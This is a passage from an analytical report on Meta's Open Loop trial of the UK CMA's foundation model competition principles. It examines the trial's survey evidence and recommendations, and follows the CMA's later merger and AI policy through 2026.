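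The methodology annex has a heading for research hypotheses but states none. The introduction lists questions about what makes foundation models hard to deploy, what regulators could do about it, how businesses might follow the principles and how the CMA could improve them. The trial is therefore closer to a structured consultation than to an experiment that tests a prediction. Open Loop calls the participants a "diverse cross-section" but does not explain how it chose them or how many others declined, and it does not reproduce the survey questions.

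Most participants built applications, adapted models or simply used them. Open Loop's chart of their roles has no category for firms that develop foundation models, although several of the CMA's principles are aimed mainly at those firms.

### What participants thought of the principles

According to Open Loop's detailed figures, 43% of participants were "somewhat familiar" with the principles at the start of the programme, 21% were generally familiar and 36% had little or no knowledge of them. So nine of the 14 had at least some familiarity, though none reported a high level. Open Loop's summary, however, puts the share who knew of the principles at less than half.

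Participants found most of the principles clear but had more trouble applying them. Only two of the 14 organisations (14%) agreed that they could align their business practices with the access principle, and 28% agreed for fair dealing. These low figures may reflect the participants more than the principles, because a council or an insurer has no scarce chips to share and no dominant product to bundle with a model. Participants were also unsure which firms the access principle was meant for.

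Participants also found some of the terms confusing. Many used "choice" for ideas that the CMA had put under "diversity", and Open Loop suggested renaming the choice principle to reflect its main concern, whether models and services work together. Participants did not know how much access or transparency would be enough. They also disagreed about what "open" meant, with some requiring the weights, code and training data, and others only the ability to download a model, see its weights and alter it. They found the CMA's diagram of the different ways to release a model useful but too technical for non-experts.

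Firms did not know whether the CMA would take the principles into account when enforcing the law. Open Loop reported "strong sentiment" that putting the principles into practice would require enforcement as well as more specific guidance, especially on transparency and interoperability. Many participants also warned that compliance costs could fall hardest on smaller companies.

### Compute, data and skills

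About 42% of participants felt they had adequate access to data, compute, expertise and funding. Many had only moderate confidence in the UK's infrastructure for foundation models. Open Loop blamed a lack of data centres and cuts to public funding, and argued that scarce UK computing capacity raised the cost of training.

Around 80% of participants considered access to data important in deciding whether to use foundation models, often because they wanted to fine-tune a model on their own records. Only one in three felt that current regulation, including data protection law, gave them confidence to use a variety of models lawfully. Open Loop concluded that strict privacy rules could reduce the number and quality of models on the market. But firms may lack confidence because the rules are unclear rather than too strict, in which case clearer guidance would help more than weaker protection.

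Public bodies and charities had particular difficulty recruiting skilled staff because they could not match private-sector pay. This also limited their use of open models, whose documentation is written for developers.

### Experience of open and closed models

Participants scored open and closed models from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The averages mostly favoured open models.

| Quality | Open models | Closed models |
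|---|---|---|
| Help with transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Diversity of available models | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ease of development | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty of staffing and integration (higher is worse) | 3.2 | 2.9 |

With 14 respondents, an average gap of 0.1 is a total difference of between one and two points, so one or two people could have produced the result on security. The gap on transparency is much larger, averaging more than one point per respondent.

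Only one of the 14 participating organisations (7%) had any experience with fully open models. The survey treated downloadable models as a separate category, so other participants may have used models like Llama. Even so, some of the scores probably reflect what participants had heard about open models rather than their own experience of using them.

### The eight recommendations

Open Loop made eight recommendations to the CMA. Some follow closely from what participants reported, while others depend more on Open Loop's own reasoning.

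| Recommendation to the CMA | Related evidence from participants |
|---|---|
| 1. Work with other regulators to encourage clear documentation of models | Half felt confident about what to tell consumers |
| 2. Use existing advice services to improve access to resources | Fewer than half had adequate resources |
| 3. Encourage the uptake of open models | Open models scored better on most qualities but were harder to staff |
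| 4. Explain concerns about partnerships and mergers, and speed up partnership reviews | Participants saw partnerships as a way to reach more models |
| 5. Make it easier to move data and models between cloud providers | Hosting restrictions complicated development |
| 6. Raise awareness of the principles | Five of the 14 knew little or nothing about them |
| 7. Define terms more clearly, perhaps in a glossary | Participants confused diversity with choice |
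| 8. Give guidance for particular roles and sectors, and connect the principles to the CMA's powers | Participants did not know who should act on some principles, or how |

The last three have the best support, because they address problems that participants had when they tried to apply the principles.

The recommendation on open models goes further than the evidence supports. Open Loop argued that these models let companies keep sensitive data under their own control and reduce barriers to entry, and recommended that the CMA support their adoption. Participants valued that control, but they also reported shortages of skilled staff and uncertainty about who is responsible when an open model causes harm. A closed model may be the better choice for a small charity. The CMA had declined to favour either type of model, so following this recommendation would have moved it closer to Meta's position.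 Meta's interest in the subject was public, as Open Loop lists the UK trial under "Open Source AI" as well as "Competition".

On partnerships, every participant agreed that having a range of models was important and valued a variety of ways to deploy them, but these answers don't show what they thought of merger control. Some participants warned that tight restrictions on collaboration might discourage innovation, but Open Loop doesn't report that a CMA review had delayed any participant's own deal. The case for faster reviews rests mainly on Open Loop's own argument that AI markets move quickly. Meta makes such deals itself, so it could benefit from faster reviews.

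Easier movement between clouds would also suit Meta, which relies partly on other companies' clouds to distribute Llama. But smaller firms would benefit too, and participants wanted a neutral industry body to write the guidelines. Open Loop also asked the CMA to develop good practice on how cloud providers disclose their prices.

Open Loop directed its request for more compute to the government, in a separate list of seven "opportunities" beyond the CMA's remit. It proposed planning reform, energy reform and public investment in computing. The list also included a visa scheme for technology workers, support for open models in future AI legislation, and controlled test environments in which start-ups could use anonymised NHS data.

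The eight recommendations do not include CMA enforcement of the principles, although participants felt strongly that enforcement was necessary. Recommendation 8 is only for the CMA to explain how the principles relate to its priorities and powers.

In the foreword, which gives Meta's own view most directly, Chris Yiu praised the CMA's "collaborative" approach and wrote that the CMA had a responsibility to fulfil its mandate "by accelerating growth in the AI sector and wider economy". Yiu also wanted to reduce conflicts between competition principles and other rules, especially data protection law, that "impede the emergence of AI champions in the UK". The CMA has a legal duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and it expects growth to follow from competition. However, a policy of creating champions could mean protecting a few successful firms from their rivals.

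### The limits of the trial

Open Loop acknowledged that companies described their own practices and might have presented them too favourably, that 14 organisations might not reflect the wider industry, and that the data covered only September and October 2024. It called the findings "not universally representative". It also advised caution because, by its count, the final principles had been in effect for only about four months. Low awareness of the principles that autumn is therefore weak evidence that the CMA had failed to publicise them.

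The list of limitations does not include Meta's commercial interest. Meta chose the subject, designed the trial and published the conclusions, and it would gain if the CMA encouraged open models or reviewed partnerships faster. Its role is clear throughout the document, and outside experts took part, which provided some check. But Open Loop published only averages and selected comments, so outsiders can't test whether another researcher would have made the same recommendations from the same answers.

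The document also contains careless errors. In a second foreword, Lie Junius of Accenture refers to "seven principles", the number in the CMA's 2023 proposal, although the annex reproduces the final six. Another passage describes workshops on red teaming and synthetic content that seem to belong to a different Open Loop programme. These errors do not affect the survey figures.

### Whether the CMA responded

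The CMA does not appear to have published a reply. Its officials attended the roundtable, so it knew about the trial. Sarah Cardell also met Meta on 1 October 2024, while the survey was under way, but the CMA's *Meetings with external organisations* (2025) gives the purpose as digital markets and the new powers to regulate them.

In December 2025, the CMA's case page for the foundation model review still listed nothing after the technical update report of April 2024. The CMA wrote there that it was continuing to monitor AI markets and "embedding" this monitoring across its work, but it did not mention a glossary or revised principles.

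The CMA works with the data protection, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* describes the six principles alongside the data protection regulator's positions on generative AI. This puts two sets of guidance in one place, as Open Loop had wanted, but does not show that Open Loop prompted it.

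### Changes to merger reviews

The CMA's later changes to merger policy come closest to what Open Loop recommended. In June 2025, the CMA (2025) consulted on new merger guidance based on "pace, predictability, proportionality, and process", which it calls the 4Ps. The final version took effect on 28 October. It sets targets of 40 working days for the stage before a formal investigation and 25 working days for announcing straightforward clearances, according to Lexis+, a legal information service.

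The guidance also explains more fully when a partnership may count as a merger. The CMA can investigate if one firm gains "material influence" over another's policy, the lowest of three levels of control in UK merger law. In its summary of responses to the consultation, the CMA (2025) said that a shareholding below 25% was unlikely to give an investor such influence without other factors. A supply agreement might do so if it required a company to buy all or most of an important input from an investor, and the investor could threaten to withdraw that input. This could apply to an AI developer that has to rent its compute from a cloud company that owns a stake in the developer.

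The CMA refused some requests for more certainty. Respondents had asked for a shareholding threshold below which a deal would always be safe, and for details of the commercial terms the CMA had examined in recent cases. The CMA said that a fixed threshold would be inconsistent with the discretion Parliament had given it, and that the terms in those cases were too specific to the industries involved.

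Open Loop had reason to call for faster reviews. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 but did not announce a decision until March 2025, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, says the CMA examined large volumes of internal documents and the partnership changed during the review. The new targets might not have saved much time, because the case turned mainly on whether the CMA had jurisdiction. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but had not gained full control. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quotes Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, as saying the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health".

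The timing does not show that Meta influenced the new merger policy. The CMA announced the 4Ps on 13 February 2025, and Open Loop's reference list shows that its authors were still consulting sources the day before, so the published report can hardly have prompted the announcement. CMA officials could have heard similar points at the roundtable, but there were other, stronger pressures on the CMA:

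- It had already made growth a core part of its strategy in early 2023, as Cardell explained in the CMA's *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024).
- In January 2025, the government removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, for not sharing "the strategic direction that this government are taking", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*.
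- The CMA itself attributed the 4Ps to talks with businesses and investors and to the government's formal guidance on its priorities. Davis Polk's *CMA merger control more investment friendly regime* (2025) describes the changes more bluntly, as a response to government pressure.

On its page about the EU's AI Act, Open Loop suggests that it influenced the law, which it says "reflects several priorities outlined in the Open Loop reports". It makes no such claim about the CMA on its page about the UK trial.

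The government then proposed changes to the law, and the CMA supported the "vast majority" of them in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026) reports. The proposals might not end the uncertainty over partnerships. Under them, the CMA would still have had grounds to review the AI partnerships it investigated, according to Mondaq's *Refining the UK competition regime proposals to change mergers and markets investigations*. The speech included no general AI bill, as SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes, so there was no obvious place for the support for open models that Open Loop wanted in AI legislation.

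### The CMA's AI work in 2026

By 2026, the CMA was applying its binding powers to AI products. In September, it revised its plans for the screens on which Google would have to offer users a choice of search services. Business Quarter's *CMA widens Google search choice proposals* (2026) reported that qualifying AI assistants could appear on these screens, though Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that they would not be guaranteed a place. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), made in October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, allowing the CMA to set conduct rules for the company. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

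The CMA used consumer law in its dealings with Meta. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that the CMA issued guidance in March 2026 confirming that businesses must follow the same consumer rules whether they use AI agents or human staff. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. Muse is a personal AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. The CMA (2026) said it had spent several weeks discussing the product with Meta, which changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers.

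The CMA expects suppliers of such agents to explain the risks and limitations, and to let customers control what an agent can access and what it can do without asking. These requirements resemble the transparency and accountability principles, but consumer law requires Meta to meet them. The CMA said it would review how Muse worked in practice and would "not hesitate to act" if it had concerns.
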